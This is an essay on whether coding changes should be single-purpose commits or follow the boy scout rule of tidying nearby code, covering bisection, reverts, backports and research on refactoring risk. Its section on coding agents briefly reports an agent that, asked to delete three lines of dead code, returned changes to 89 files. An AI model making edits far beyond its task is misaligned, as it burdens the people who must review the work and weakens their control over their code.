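# Single-purpose commits and the boy scout rule: which software engineering norms should coding agents inherit?

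## What do the two norms say, and where do they collide?

Programmers learn two rules for changing existing code. One is to limit each commit, or recorded change, to a single purpose. The other, the boy scout rule, is to leave code a little cleaner than they found it. The rules conflict when someone fixing one thing notices another, such as a bad name, duplicated code or a second bug. AI systems now make many of the changes that programmers used to make by hand, so somebody has to decide which of these rules the systems should follow.

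### How a change enters a codebase

A program's source code is text stored in files, sometimes thousands of them, which together make up its codebase. Teams keep the codebase under version control, using a tool such as Git to store past versions of the files and record who changed what. A developer edits a private copy and then makes a commit, which is a recorded set of edits with a message describing them. The lines a commit adds and removes are its diff, and each continuous block of changed lines in the diff is a hunk.

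On many teams, a colleague must read a commit before it joins the shared code, a step called code review. On GitHub, the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a parallel line of work) into another. A pull request holds one or more commits. Reviewers comment on lines of the diff while automated tests run, and someone merges the work once the reviewers are satisfied. Google calls its unit of review a changelist, or CL. Linux developers email patches, singly or in series.

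Refactoring is restructuring code without changing what it does. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) adds that the purpose is to make the code easier to understand and modify. Renaming a variable is refactoring, but fixing a bug, however small, is not, because it changes the program's behavior. Cleanup is a broader term for any improvement to existing code that the task did not require.

### The two norms

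A single-purpose commit makes one logical change. Eric Sink's *Group your commits logically* says to include every change the task needed and nothing else. The rule limits a commit's purpose rather than its size. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* puts one change that touches many files in a single patch, but asks for two patches when a bug fix and a speed improvement affect the same driver. *One Change Per Patch*, from the developers of the version control system Mercurial, offers a rough test, which is that a description that needs the word "and" probably covers more than one change. Programmers also call these commits atomic, though "atomic commit" has a separate technical meaning, a commit that takes effect either completely or not at all.

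Robert C. Martin ("Uncle Bob") adapted the boy scout rule from the scouts' rule about campgrounds. In his version, programmers should always check in, or commit, a module (a unit of code) cleaner than when they checked it out. In *The Boy Scout Rule*, Martin asks them to clean up at least one thing per visit, which can be as small as giving one variable a better name.

### A bug in an invoice

Suppose customers complain that their invoices leave out the last item. A developer takes on the repair and opens this function, written in Python:

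```python
def invoice_total(items):
    tax = 0
    for i in range(len(items) - 1):
        price = items[i].price
        if items[i].quantity >= 10:
            price = price * 0.9
        tax = tax + price * items[i].quantity
    return tax + sales_tax(tax)
```

The loop should visit every item, but the `- 1` stops it one short. For single items costing 10, 20 and 30, the function adds up 30 before tax when it should reach 60. Deleting the `- 1` repairs it. While reading, the developer notices four other things:

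- (a) The variable `tax` doesn't hold tax. It holds the running total of prices before tax.
- (b) The three lines that set the price and apply a bulk discount appear again, word for word, in `refund_total`.
- (c) `sales_tax`, the function that works out the tax, cuts off fractions of a cent where it should round them, so some totals come out a cent low.
- (d) The formatting is inconsistent throughout the file. Spacing, quotation marks and line breaks follow no one pattern.

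Read strictly, the norms give these answers:

| What the developer noticed | Single-purpose commit | Boy scout rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Misleading name | Keep it out of the fix | Renaming it is enough to comply |
| (b) Duplicated block | Keep it out of the fix | Removing it would also be enough |
| (c) Rounding bug | Keep it out of the fix: it is a second bug | Outside the rule's usual examples, which concern structure and not wrong answers |
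| (d) Formatting | Keep it out of the fix | An improvement, but more than the rule demands |

The single-purpose column is repetitive because the strict form of that norm has no exception for small changes. Mercurial's developers list formatting, style changes, unrelated typos and bug fixes among the changes that contributors should never combine. The diff partly shows why. The repair alone changes one line. Renaming `tax` to `subtotal` changes three more, one of them directly above the repaired line, so the first hunk mixes both purposes and the reviewer has to separate them. Reformatting the file as well could leave the repair as one changed line among hundreds. A commit or pull request that mixes purposes like this is called a tangled change.

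The boy scout rule doesn't require developers to fix everything in sight, so one who renames `tax` and stops has complied. Martin's own examples in the first chapter of *Clean Code* (2008) include one better variable name and "one small bit of duplication", which match (a) and (b) almost exactly. But he wants the cleanup done before the module is checked back in, which most naturally means a single commit with both the fix and the new name. On that reading, the two norms collide even when the cleanup is only a renamed variable.

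### Required, preparatory and merely nearby

People who complain that a change contains "extra" edits may have quite different things in mind.

Some edits look extra but are required, because the fix stops working without them. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) identifies required edits by taking finished patches that passed their tests, undoing one block of changed lines at a time, and rerunning the tests. If the tests fail, the patch needed the block. For example, putting the `- 1` back brings back the invoice bug, while changing `subtotal` back to `tax` doesn't affect the totals. Required edits can be far from the faulty line. The grading rules in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) treat imports, helper functions and type definitions as "mechanically required" when the function that the task concerns uses them.

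The undo-and-retest procedure depends on the quality of the tests. When Goel and colleagues ran it on patches by human developers, using the tests alone, it marked 33% of the code blocks as unneeded. A stricter version, which also compared the program's behavior on further inputs, marked only 3%. The procedure would also count the test that the developer writes to catch the invoice bug if it comes back as unneeded, because `invoice_total` works without it. Yet few people would call that test clutter, and Google's *Small CLs* says related tests should be included in the change they cover.

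Preparatory refactoring, by contrast, makes a fix or feature easier but isn't required for it. Fowler (2015), in *An example of preparatory refactoring*, quotes the programmer Kent Beck's advice to "make the change easy, then make the easy change". Fowler wanted to extend a tool that highlights lines of code in his articles so that it could highlight ranges of lines. He first inserted a function that returned its input unchanged. Next he had it split the text into pieces and rejoin them, with the tests passing throughout. He then added the highlighting, which was now a trivial edit.

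The invoice repair needs no such preparation, since deleting three characters is already easy. But if `refund_total` contained a copy of the whole loop, including the `- 1`, and the complaint also covered refunds, the developer could move the loop into one shared function and correct it once. Removing the duplication would then be preparation for the fix. Whether an edit counts as preparatory therefore depends on the task, and a reviewer can't always tell from the diff. Preparation can still have its own commit, and GitHub's *Write Better Commits, Build Better Projects* (2022) recommends placing it immediately before the commit that relies on it.

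The remaining cleanup is merely near the fix. In the original example, this includes (a), (b) and (d), because the fix is no harder without them. Fowler (2014), in *Workflows of Refactoring*, calls this litter-pickup, though he would probably class (a) as comprehension refactoring. If the developer spent ten minutes working out that `tax` holds a subtotal, they can record what they learned in the new name and save the next reader the same ten minutes. That is a good reason to rename the variable, but it doesn't make deleting `- 1` easier.

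The rounding bug is also nearby, but developers should be most careful with it and should not treat the fix as tidying. Correcting `sales_tax` changes what some customers pay. It also changes the result of every other function that calls `sales_tax`, and somebody may have to explain the new figures to the accounts department.

### Whether to clean up, and how to package it

Much of the apparent conflict goes away once two questions are apart. Should the developer do the cleanup at all? And if so, should it share a commit with the fix? The boy scout rule is mainly an answer to the first of these and the single-purpose norm to the second. A developer who wanted to deal with everything could satisfy both norms with five commits, whose messages might read:

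```
Include the last item in invoice_total
Rename tax to subtotal in invoice_total
Share the discount calculation with refund_total
Round sales tax to the nearest cent
Apply one formatting style to the billing file
```

People who favor cleanup often recommend keeping it separate from other changes. The consultancy Xebia printed the boy scout rule on a flash card, and its *Leave the campground cleaner than you found it* warns programmers against mixing cleanup into their regular commits. Fowler describes refactoring and adding function as two hats, and a programmer can wear only one at a time, even if they swap every couple of minutes. Beck, in *Structure & Behavior PRs*, suggests that teams try limiting each pull request to either structural or behavioral changes. Code with Jason's *Refactorings should be atomic* recommends giving even a one-line tidy-up its own commit, because harmless-looking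 edits can break unrelated features, but makes an exception for cleanup directly in the path of the work.

So the dispute over packaging is mostly about very small cleanups, for which a separate commit can take longer than the edit. Google allows a bug fix to include a corrected local variable name, which would permit (a) and probably nothing else on the list.

Dividing the work into separate commits doesn't fully reconcile the two norms. A reviewer who expected one changed line and receives all five commits in one pull request still has to read every one of them. Separate pull requests help, and GitHub supports stacks of small ones that depend on each other, but each needs its own description and approval.

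That overhead affects whether programmers clean up at all. In *Opportunistic Refactoring*, Fowler (2011) lets a programmer who is in the middle of something else make a note and return to the mess the same day. He also observes that cleanups put off to another day often don't happen, and he distrusts any practice that adds friction to small improvements. A team that insists on packaging cleanup separately may end up doing less of it, even if nobody objects to cleanup itself.

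A cleanup can have its own single-purpose commit and still be a bad idea. The third commit in the list shares the discount calculation, on the assumption that invoices and refunds should always use the same discount. If the company later changes the terms for refunds only, somebody will have to separate the two calculations again.

### Why coding agents reopen both questions

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code to carry out a task given in ordinary language. An agent asked to fix `invoice_total` reads the same eight lines as the developer and can come across the same four distractions.

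Whether an agent should act on them is less clear than it is for a person. A developer on the team may know why refunds and invoices have separate discount code, or know whom to ask. An agent may have only the repository and a one-sentence request. Writing the cleanup also takes the agent very little effort, while the person who asked for a one-line repair still has to read all the changes. In an extreme case described in *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent asked to remove three lines of dead code returned 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. Using the undo-and-retest procedure on a standard set of Python tasks, Goel and colleagues found that about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in an average developer patch. Under the stricter version, which also compares behavior, developer patches had the smaller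 share of unneeded code.

Separating changes into single-purpose commits may also be easier for an agent than for a person. Tedium is one reason people don't split their work into five commits, but an agent can write five commit messages in seconds, if it can tell the purposes apart. Goel and colleagues graded the blocks of each run's final patch, not its commits, so an agent got no credit for dividing its work well. An agent can also leave `sales_tax` alone and mention the missing fractions of a cent in its reply, so that the person who asked for the fix can decide what to do about them.

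## What does a single-purpose commit make possible?

Version control tools handle changes one commit at a time. A developer who tests, undoes or copies a commit gets everything in it, wanted or not. Most of the case for single-purpose commits follows from this, so a team that rarely tests, undoes or copies individual commits has less to gain from them.

### Reviewing a change against its description

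A reviewer compares a diff with its commit message. If the message is "Include the last item in invoice_total" and the diff deletes `- 1` from a loop, the comparison takes a few seconds. It takes longer if the same commit also renames `tax`. Reviewers also can't accept half a commit. Someone who wants the invoice fix but dislikes a shared discount function in the same commit has to send both back. The Linux kernel documentation states that each patch should be justifiable on its own merits, which avoids this problem.

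Important fixes can also get lost when they are mixed with other changes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches*, maintainers will probably pass over a patch that fixes a critical security bug but also rearranges a few data structures and reformats the code. This warning is based on experience rather than measurement, but researchers have also run experiments on how mixed changes affect reviewers.

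Kernel developers are especially strict about code that moves from one file to another. The patch that moves the code may not change it, even to correct its style. A diff shows a move of 200 lines as 200 deletions and 200 additions, so if one of those lines also changed, the reviewer has to compare the two blocks to find it. When the edit has its own patch, the diff shows the changed line and little else.

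Kernel developers finish a change, then split it into pieces that make sense to a reader, rather than posting the steps they actually took. This can be frustrating and slow, according to *Posting patches*. It's also possible to split a change too finely. One developer posted the edits to a single file as 500 separate patches, which was unpopular on the mailing list.

### Finding the commit that broke something

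Suppose a feature worked in the last release but fails now, after 1,024 commits. Bisection finds the commit that broke it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the commits that remain. If the feature works at the first midpoint, a later commit broke it, and if it fails, that commit or an earlier one did. Either way, 512 commits remain. The next test leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Git's `git bisect` command chooses the midpoints, and it can run the whole search automatically if a developer supplies a script that can tell working versions from broken ones.

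Now suppose the developers had packed the same work eight changes to a commit:

| Tests run | One change per commit | Eight changes per commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,024 commits left | 128 commits left |
| 7 | 8 commits left | 1 commit left, containing 8 changes |
| 10 | 1 commit left | Still 1 commit, unless someone splits it |

The search over larger commits ends three tests sooner, but it ends at a commit with eight changes. Narrowing those to one takes three more halvings, which Git can't do. A developer has to split the diff, build the program with four of the changes, test it and repeat. If one change needs another to build, or two edit the same lines, some combinations won't run and the developer may have to read the entire diff.

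In a 2009 paper on bisection in Git's documentation, Linux kernel developer Ingo Molnar recalls that before Git existed, he spent days sorting patches into what were in effect standalone commits. He calls bisecting this way "a tool of absolute last resort". With `git bisect`, a search of about 15 steps took him 20 to 30 minutes at best, and he ran one roughly every day.

Small commits barely lengthen the search, since doubling the number of commits adds one test. Gao, Wüst and colleagues (*BISCEPTER*, 2026) simulated standard bisection on bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database. Bisection needed 16 to 18 tests on average, in histories of roughly 74,000 to 222,000 commits. Half of the faulty commits were in the most recent 0.69% of the history. In a project with 200,000 commits, that is roughly the latest 1,400, so 1,024 suspects is a realistic number.

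There is less evidence on how much time single-purpose commits save overall. The paper in Git's documentation quotes a developer, Andreas Ericsson, whose team cut its average time from bug report to fix from 142.6 hours to 16.2. But the team had also moved to Git, started writing a test for each regression and made bisection routine, so the figures can't show what small commits contributed.

### Why every step has to work

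A bisection can land on any commit, including one in the middle of a patch series, so the kernel's developers require that the kernel build and run properly after every patch.

If a commit doesn't build, the person bisecting can tell Git to skip it and try another. But if the commit that introduced the bug is next to skipped commits, Git can only list the commits that might have introduced it. Broken commits tend to come in runs, because a breakage lasts until someone repairs it. If the bug was introduced during a run of eight commits that don't build, bisection narrows the search no further than it would with one commit containing all eight changes.

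A commit that builds but contains a temporary bug can be worse than one that doesn't build, because the developer may mistake that bug for the one they are looking for and mark a good version as bad. The Linux kernel documentation's *Bisecting a regression* warns that a single wrong answer will misdirect the rest of the search.

The requirement also limits how finely a developer can split a change. A developer who renames a function has to update every call to it in the same commit, or the program won't build at that commit. A single-purpose commit may therefore touch many files.

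Bisection can identify the wrong patch even when a series builds at every step. Suppose ten patches add a new storage system, where the first nine add code that nothing uses yet and the tenth switches it on. If the fourth patch contains a bug, every version up to the ninth still passes the test because the faulty code never runs, and the tenth fails. Bisection then identifies the tenth patch as the cause, though it may be a single correct line. *Posting patches* advises developers to avoid this, whenever possible, by making new code active in the patch that adds it.

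The advice conflicts with a common precaution. *Reverting Commits in Client Apps*, from engineers at the payments app Cash App, suggests finishing a risky feature with a small commit that a developer can quickly revert to disable the feature. This commit closely resembles the tenth patch. It makes the feature easy to turn off but makes the bug harder to locate. I don't expect one rule to suit both a team that can ship a correction within the hour and one whose users keep the faulty version for months.

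### Undoing a change

When a developer reverts a commit, Git makes a new commit that restores the lines the old one removed and removes the lines it added. A Google engineer's post, *dont rollback rollbacks* (jmmv.dev, 2018), describes the company's standard response to a problem as "rollback first, ask questions later". Reverting is quick because nobody has to understand the fault first. It gets the build working again while somebody finds out what went wrong, though the literature review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) points out that it doesn't repair the fault.

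Suppose a commit tangles together five changes, each with an independent 3% chance of containing a fault serious enough to revert. The chance that none of them has such a fault is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so the commit has about a 14% chance of needing to be reverted.

Over 100 such commits, the team would expect about 14 reverts. These would remove about 71 changes, 15 faulty and 56 sound, and somebody would have to extract the sound ones and submit them again. With one change per commit, there would be 15 reverts and no sound changes lost.

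Losing good work from the codebase is disruptive, at least at Google. In *SafeRevert*, Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues (2024) considered what would happen if the company automatically reverted every change that its fault-finding system blamed. It would revert about 300 to 500 changes a day, 20 to 130 of them wrongly. A developer whose change was wrongly reverted might then have to debug another team's tests, and Henderson and colleagues wanted fewer than one such mistake a day. Losing a good change because it shared a commit with a bad one is less disruptive, since the developer can at least see why it was reverted.

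The calculation assumes that each commit can be reverted alone, which isn't always true. Suppose the developer from the invoice example moves the discount calculation into a shared function, and a month later a colleague writes a `quote_total` that calls it. Reverting the old commit would now break `quote_total`. A revert may also cause a merge conflict when later commits have changed the same lines. Single-purpose commits make a clean revert more likely, especially soon after the merge.

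### Copying a fix to an older release

Many programs have several versions in use at once. People on last year's release want bug fixes without this year's features, so maintainers copy selected fixes back to that release, which is called backporting. Git's `cherry-pick` command applies one commit's change to another branch. Most Linux installations run kernels that receive fixes this way.

If the fix is tangled with a new feature, either the old release gets the feature too, or someone separates them by hand and ships an untested combination. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* sets limits that exclude most tangled changes. A patch for an older kernel can be at most 100 lines long, including the unchanged lines shown around each edit. It must be obviously correct, fix a real bug and follow the one-problem-per-patch rule. An earlier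 version of the document read, "It must fix only one thing." If the invoice developer had reformatted the whole billing file in the same commit as the repair, the patch would probably fail on length alone.

Even in its own commit, cleanup can make a fix harder to backport. Git uses the surrounding lines to help find where a fix belongs, and stops with a conflict if they don't match. Suppose the developer renames `tax` to `subtotal` first and repairs the loop afterward. In the new version, the line above the repair is `subtotal = 0`. In last year's release it is still `tax = 0`, so Git stops and someone has to resolve a conflict over a one-line fix. If the repair comes before the rename, it applies cleanly. A developer who expects a fix to be backported therefore has a good reason to commit it before the cleanup.

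In *Backporting and conflict resolution*, a guide for kernel developers, Nossum calls a patch like the rename incidental because it touches the same code but doesn't materially change what the code does. The person backporting can leave it out. A prerequisite is a patch the fix depends on, such as one that adds a function the fix edits, and it may have to be copied first. This distinction is much easier to apply when renames and new functions are in separate commits.

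Preparatory refactoring causes a subtler problem. If the developer merged two copies of the faulty loop before correcting it, last year's release still has both, and each needs the fix. Someone who backports only the final commit could easily fix the invoice code and miss the refund code. Nossum says this happens quite often when developers have moved repeated code into a shared function.

Separate commits still need their dependencies written down, because a patch that can be copied without conflict can still be incorrect on its own. Nossum describes two kernel patches to neighboring code, one that saved and restored a processor register and a later one that used it. Someone could copy the later patch alone without conflict, but the kernel would then overwrite the register without first saving its value.

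### Finding out why a line exists

Code shows what a program does, but often not why. Two years after the invoice repair, a programmer may wonder why `sales_tax` rounds to the nearest cent when other functions in the file drop fractions of a cent. `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. If that commit is "Round sales tax to the nearest cent", its message can explain the decision and link to the complaint behind it. If the rounding went in with "Include the last item in invoice_total", the message explains a different change, and the programmer may conclude that the rounding was an accident.

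Maintainers read these messages when deciding whether to backport a patch, and developers read them when chasing a bug. A coding agent repairing a bug can read them too. When bisection identifies the commit that introduced a bug, kernel developers name that commit in the fix's message, after the tag `Fixes:`. Maintainers of older kernels can often work out from this which releases need the fix.

Cleanup makes line history harder to trace, even when it has its own commit. After a commit that reformats the billing file, `git blame` lists that commit for every line it altered, and the programmer has to run the command again on an older version to find the previous change. A separate formatting commit is at least easy to recognize and skip. If the reformatting shares a commit with a real change, the programmer has to check whether the line they care about was only reformatted.

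A commit that both moves a file and rewrites most of it can disconnect the file from its earlier history. When a file disappears and a similar one appears elsewhere, Git by default treats this as a rename only if the two have at least half their content in common. The risk of losing this history is another reason for the kernel's rule that moved code must stay unchanged in the patch that moves it.

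### When the benefits shrink

Many teams squash each pull request when they merge it, combining all its commits into one. Five single-purpose commits for the invoice work would then enter the main history as one tangled commit. The reviewer would still benefit from the split, but anyone who later bisects, reverts, backports or reads a line's history would have to work with the whole pull request. A team that squashes therefore has to apply the single-purpose rule to pull requests if it wants these later benefits.

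Squashing hides more when each merge contains more. Git's `--first-parent` bisection option has a similar effect because it treats each merged branch as one step. When Gao and colleagues followed MariaDB's history this way, only 113 faulty commits appeared, compared with 540 in the full history. MariaDB is an extreme case, because some of its merges bring in the entire development history of a minor version. Squashing a pull request that changes 30 lines for one purpose hides very little.

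Squashing also has the advantage that developers don't have to keep the program working after every intermediate commit, since those commits never reach the main branch. The manual recommends `--first-parent` for a similar reason, when a branch contained broken commits but the merged result worked. I think squashing small pull requests is reasonable for a team whose developers commit half-finished work several times a day.

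Single-purpose commits keep some of their value for finding faults even in a project that never bisects. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) describes how Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tests performance on batches of commits. When a batch turns out slower, Mozilla reruns the relevant tests on every commit in it, often in parallel. A batch of 16 can require up to 16 test runs at once, where bisection would need four in sequence. Mozilla spends more on computing to find the responsible commit sooner, but if that commit mixes unrelated changes, someone still has to search inside it for the cause. The benefit is smaller for projects whose tests catch nearly every fault before merging, and for intermittent faults, which can mislead an ordinary bisection.

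Single-purpose commits help short-lived code the least. According to the paper in Git's documentation, regressions may not be a big problem in software that people write, use for a while without much further development and then throw away. A script that will run once to move customer records to a new database has no older releases to maintain, and probably nobody will need to understand its code later. Someone may still have to review it before it runs, and separate changes make that review easier.

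## What does the boy scout rule ask for, and does it pay?

Code that nobody will read again gains little from single-purpose commits and even less from cleanup. Improving a name or shortening a function takes time now and saves time only when somebody next works on the same code. Whether the boy scout rule is worth following therefore depends on how often people return to the code, how much time an improvement saves them, and how often a cleanup breaks something.

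### What Martin asks for

Martin makes two demands in his chapter of *97 Things Every Programmer Should Know* (2010). Programmers must keep any code they add to a module clean, and they must make one small cleanup per visit, whoever left the mess. Renaming `tax` would meet the second demand, and so would splitting one function that is a little too long, another of the examples in *Clean Code*.

Martin argues that if everyone followed the rule, software systems would gradually get better instead of deteriorating, and teams would start to care for the whole system. He offers no measurements. The prediction also depends heavily on the first demand, since a team that fixes one bad name in every commit but adds two still makes the code worse.

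His later wording is, if anything, stricter. In the second edition of *Clean Code*, Martin (2025) places the rule under a programmer's promise to "fearlessly and relentlessly improve my creations at every opportunity", which leaves little room for asking whether a particular improvement is worth the effort.

### Fowler's case for cleaning up along the way

Fowler tells programmers to refactor only if they expect to recover the time through faster work later. By that standard, developers would leave a clumsy name alone in a file that nobody expects to open again, while under Martin's rule they would fix it.

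The two standards mostly agree in practice, because people following the rule clean up code they are already working on. In *Opportunistic Refactoring*, Fowler points out that small improvements on every visit accumulate in the code people visit most, where clean code is most valuable. Suppose 10 files in a codebase change every week and the other 90 change once a year. With one improvement per visit, each busy file gets 52 improvements in a year and each quiet file gets one. Without anyone setting priorities, the 10 busy files receive 520 of the 610 improvements, or about 85%.

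*Can Clean New Code reduce Technical Debt Density?* (Digkas, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2020) recounts an example from Google that supports Fowler's warning about postponed cleanups. In 2009 Google asked its engineers to spend a week clearing warnings from a tool that checks code for likely mistakes. The engineers filed bug reports for almost half of the warnings they reviewed, so they evidently thought many mattered, but they fixed only 16% of the total.

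Fowler goes further and says that a team that refactors well should hardly ever need to plan refactoring. That is harder to accept. In *Code Improvement Practices at Meta*, Mockus, Rigby and colleagues (2025) warn that individual developers may avoid the most fragile code because changing it takes a long time and requires agreement from several parts of the organization. If everyone cleans up only what they can manage in a few minutes, the worst code may stay as it is.

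### What has to be in place first

The first condition of Fowler's advice is good tests. He refactors only when every test passes, so that a new failure points to the refactoring. Where tests are sparse, he suggests adding one or two, or making a deliberate error to see whether a test fails. The invoice developer could change the bulk discount from 10% to 20% and run the tests. If they all still pass, they don't check the discount calculation, and moving it into a shared function could introduce an error that they would miss.

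Developers also need to combine their work often. Suppose one developer spends two weeks on a separate branch, adding new calls to `sales_tax`, while a colleague renames that function on the main branch. Git may merge the two branches without reporting a conflict, because the developers edited different lines, but the program will call a function that no longer exists. To avoid this, people don't refactor while long branches are open, which worries Fowler more than the broken merge itself. He thinks the problem is worst with branches that last more than a couple of days.

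Code ownership can also discourage cleanup. Fowler wants programmers to fix a problem even if it's in a distant part of the codebase. If only the refunds team may edit `refund_total`, the invoice developer can't remove the duplicated discount code without asking them, and may decide not to bother.

Finally, a programmer has to know when to stop, because one repair can lead to another and take up the whole afternoon. Fowler advises fixing a problem immediately if the fix is simple or helps with the current task, and leaving it for another visit if it starts taking longer than is reasonable. This condition is the hardest to write down as a rule, because what is "reasonable" depends on how much the improvement is likely to save.

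### A break-even example

Suppose a cleanup takes 15 minutes, including review. It has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that takes 300 minutes to find and repair, and it saves two minutes each time somebody works on the code later. These figures are invented, but a developer has to estimate the same quantities.

The expected cost of the fault is 1% of 300 minutes, or 3 minutes, which brings the cost of the cleanup to 18 minutes. At two minutes a visit, the team recovers that cost at the ninth later visit:

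(15 + 0.01 × 300) ÷ 2 = 9

If people work on the code once a month, the cleanup breaks even after nine months. If they work on it twice a year, it takes four and a half years, and by then somebody may have deleted or rewritten the function.

Changing one figure at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption changed | Visit at which the team recovers the cost |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9th |
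| The cleanup takes 5 minutes | 4th |
| The risk of a fault is 5% | 15th |
| Each visit saves 30 seconds | 36th |
| A fault costs 6,000 minutes | 38th |

In billing code, the last row is the main concern. A fault could lead to incorrect invoices, refunds and apologies as well as take up a developer's time, so even a small chance of one can cost more than the cleanup itself.

The calculation also counts everyone's minutes equally. The developer and the reviewer spend the 15 minutes now, and whoever works on the code later saves time. Martin's rule encourages people to clean up anyway, which is useful when the team would gain but the person doing the cleanup would not.

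### Preparatory refactoring can pay immediately

Preparatory refactoring can save time on the current task, before anyone returns to the code. Suppose a feature would take 90 minutes to add to the code as it stands. If 20 minutes of restructuring reduces that to 50, the whole job takes 70 minutes, which saves 20. Subtracting the 3 minutes expected to be lost to faults in the earlier example still leaves a saving of 17 minutes.

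Fowler compares restructuring code before adding a feature to scraping a surface and taping its edges before painting. Doing the restructuring as a separate step also makes mistakes easier to trace. If a test fails during that step, the restructuring probably caused it, and if one fails afterward, the feature probably did.

Preparatory refactoring is much easier to justify, both to a reviewer and to whoever is paying for the feature, than cleaning up code that merely happens to be nearby. The developer still has to estimate the benefit, but only for work they are about to do and already partly understand. Estimating the benefit of a nearby cleanup means guessing what other people will do over the next year.

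### Does cleanup make later work faster?

Nobody appears to have tested the boy scout rule directly, by comparing similar teams or modules with and without it. The closest evidence comes from Meta, where Mockus and colleagues followed one part of the company through six months of planned cleanup, in which engineers made more than 1,000 cleanup changes to more than 1,000 files. The researchers then compared all changes to those files in the three months before the cleanup with those in the three months after.

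The median time to write a change fell by 41% in files where engineers had removed dead code (code that nothing uses) and by 77% in files where they had broken up the most complex code. Changes to both groups of files also became less likely to cause an outage, though it isn't clear by how much. For dead code, the paper gives an odds ratio of 5.2, but its published proportions give about 2.4.

These effects are large, but the comparison can't show that cleanup caused all of them. The researchers didn't compare writing time against a matched group of uncleaned files. If teams cleaned up after finishing a difficult feature, the next three months would probably have been easier anyway. The engineers were also doing planned work on code they had picked for improvement, which is very different from renaming one variable while fixing a bug.

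Other results are more modest. Mockus and colleagues describe an earlier study by Geppert and others, in which engineers reworked 30,000 lines of a 7-million-line system and the effort needed for each later change fell by 11%. Digkas and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Wilking and others, which found no direct improvement from refactoring in the time people took to fix planted errors and add new requirements. The two minutes saved in the break-even example would be 10% of a 20-minute visit, close to Geppert's figure and far below Meta's, and a single better name may save less than that.

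Cleanup might have a second benefit, if messy code encourages people to write more of it. Programmers call this the broken windows theory, after the idea that visible disorder in a neighborhood invites more disorder. Andrew Hunt and David Thomas popularized it among programmers in 1999, without evidence from software. *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (2022) tested whether existing shortcuts in code cause developers to add more, and concluded that they do. *Broken Windows* (2024) found that how closely developers follow coding guidelines is related to how the existing code looks. If cleanup improves the next person's work as well as speeding it up, the break-even example underestimates its value. Cleanup doesn't always change what people do, though. One Meta engineer split up a file that colleagues kept adding to, and reported that they carried on exactly as before.

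### Why clean new code is a different question

Technical debt is the extra work a team will have to do later because of shortcuts in its code. Digkas and colleagues measured it in 27 open-source Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, covering 56,890 commits. They used SonarQube, a tool that looks for violations of coding rules and estimates how many minutes each would take to fix. Technical debt density is the total number of minutes divided by the number of lines of code.

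In every project, new functions had a lower density than the rest of the system in most revisions, from 61% of revisions in one project to 86% in another. When new code was cleaner than the existing code, the whole system's density usually fell.

Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a system has 10,000 lines and 5,000 minutes of debt, a density of 0.5 minutes per line. If developers add 1,000 lines with only 200 minutes of debt, the system has 5,200 minutes of debt in 11,000 lines. Its density has fallen to about 0.47, even though its total debt has risen and the old code has not changed.

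The study therefore bears on Martin's first demand, that programmers add only clean code, and not on the second. A team could get the same result by writing good new functions and never touching an old one. Digkas and colleagues also tracked changes to existing functions, and those that reduced a function's debt usually coincided with a fall in the system's debt density. But they calculated that density partly from the same functions, and the changes included bug fixes and new features as well as cleanup. They make no claim about cause and effect.

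SonarQube also misses some of the problems the boy scout rule is meant to fix. It can flag an overcomplicated function, but not a variable called `tax` that holds a subtotal.

### How often refactoring introduces faults

Refactoring isn't supposed to change what a program does, but mistakes can introduce bugs. To find out how often this happens, researchers usually work backward from bug fixes. They take the lines that a fix changed and look up which earlier commit last changed them, much as `git blame` does. If that commit contained a refactoring, they treat the refactoring as a possible cause of the bug. This method can identify the wrong commit, because the last commit to change a line isn't always the one that introduced the bug.

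In *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues (2012) studied 12,922 hand-checked refactorings in three Java programs. They concluded that about 15% of bug fixes were probably needed because of refactoring. But they compared whole releases, so they could have blamed a refactoring for a fault that another change introduced in the same class (a unit of Java code) between the same two releases.

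*On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti, 2020) repeated the study on 103 projects, this time commit by commit. In the median Apache project, a commit's odds of leading to a later fix were 2.13 times as high if it contained a refactoring in the file concerned. When the researchers counted only refactorings that touched the same lines as the fix, the figure dropped to 1.13, almost no difference.

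The kind of refactoring matters more than that average suggests. An odds ratio below 1 means that commits with that refactoring were less likely than other commits to lead to a fix on the same lines:

| Refactoring | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Rename a method (a function inside a class) | 0.54 |
| Rename a variable | 0.65 |
| Move some lines into a new method in the same class | 0.86 |
| Move a method to another class | 1.15 |
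| Move some lines into a new method in another class | 1.52 |
| Split a class in two | 1.65 |

The smallest improvements that satisfy Martin are also among the safest. Renaming `tax` belongs near the top of this table. Sharing the discount calculation with `refund_total` belongs further down, and how far depends on where the shared function goes.

Di Penta and colleagues then read 384 of the suspect cases themselves. They held the refactoring responsible in only 147, or 38%. In 68 cases, the bug existed before the refactoring, which had only moved or rearranged the code containing it. In another 74, other edits in the same commit had caused the bug. The remaining 95 involved tangled and often huge commits, where the researchers thought the refactoring was unlikely to be the cause but struggled to identify the real one. The 38% covers only refactorings already under suspicion, so it isn't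 the rate at which refactorings in general cause bugs.

A larger set of refactorings gives a rough upper limit. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025) examined 27,450 refactorings in 12 Java projects, all in code that already had structural problems. The code later became faulty, from any cause, after 5.77% of refactorings done singly and 1.75% of those done in groups. Multiplying 5.77% by Di Penta's 38% gives a little over 2%. The two studies used different methods, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests the 1% in the break-even example is a reasonable guess for a small cleanup and too low for a more ambitious one.

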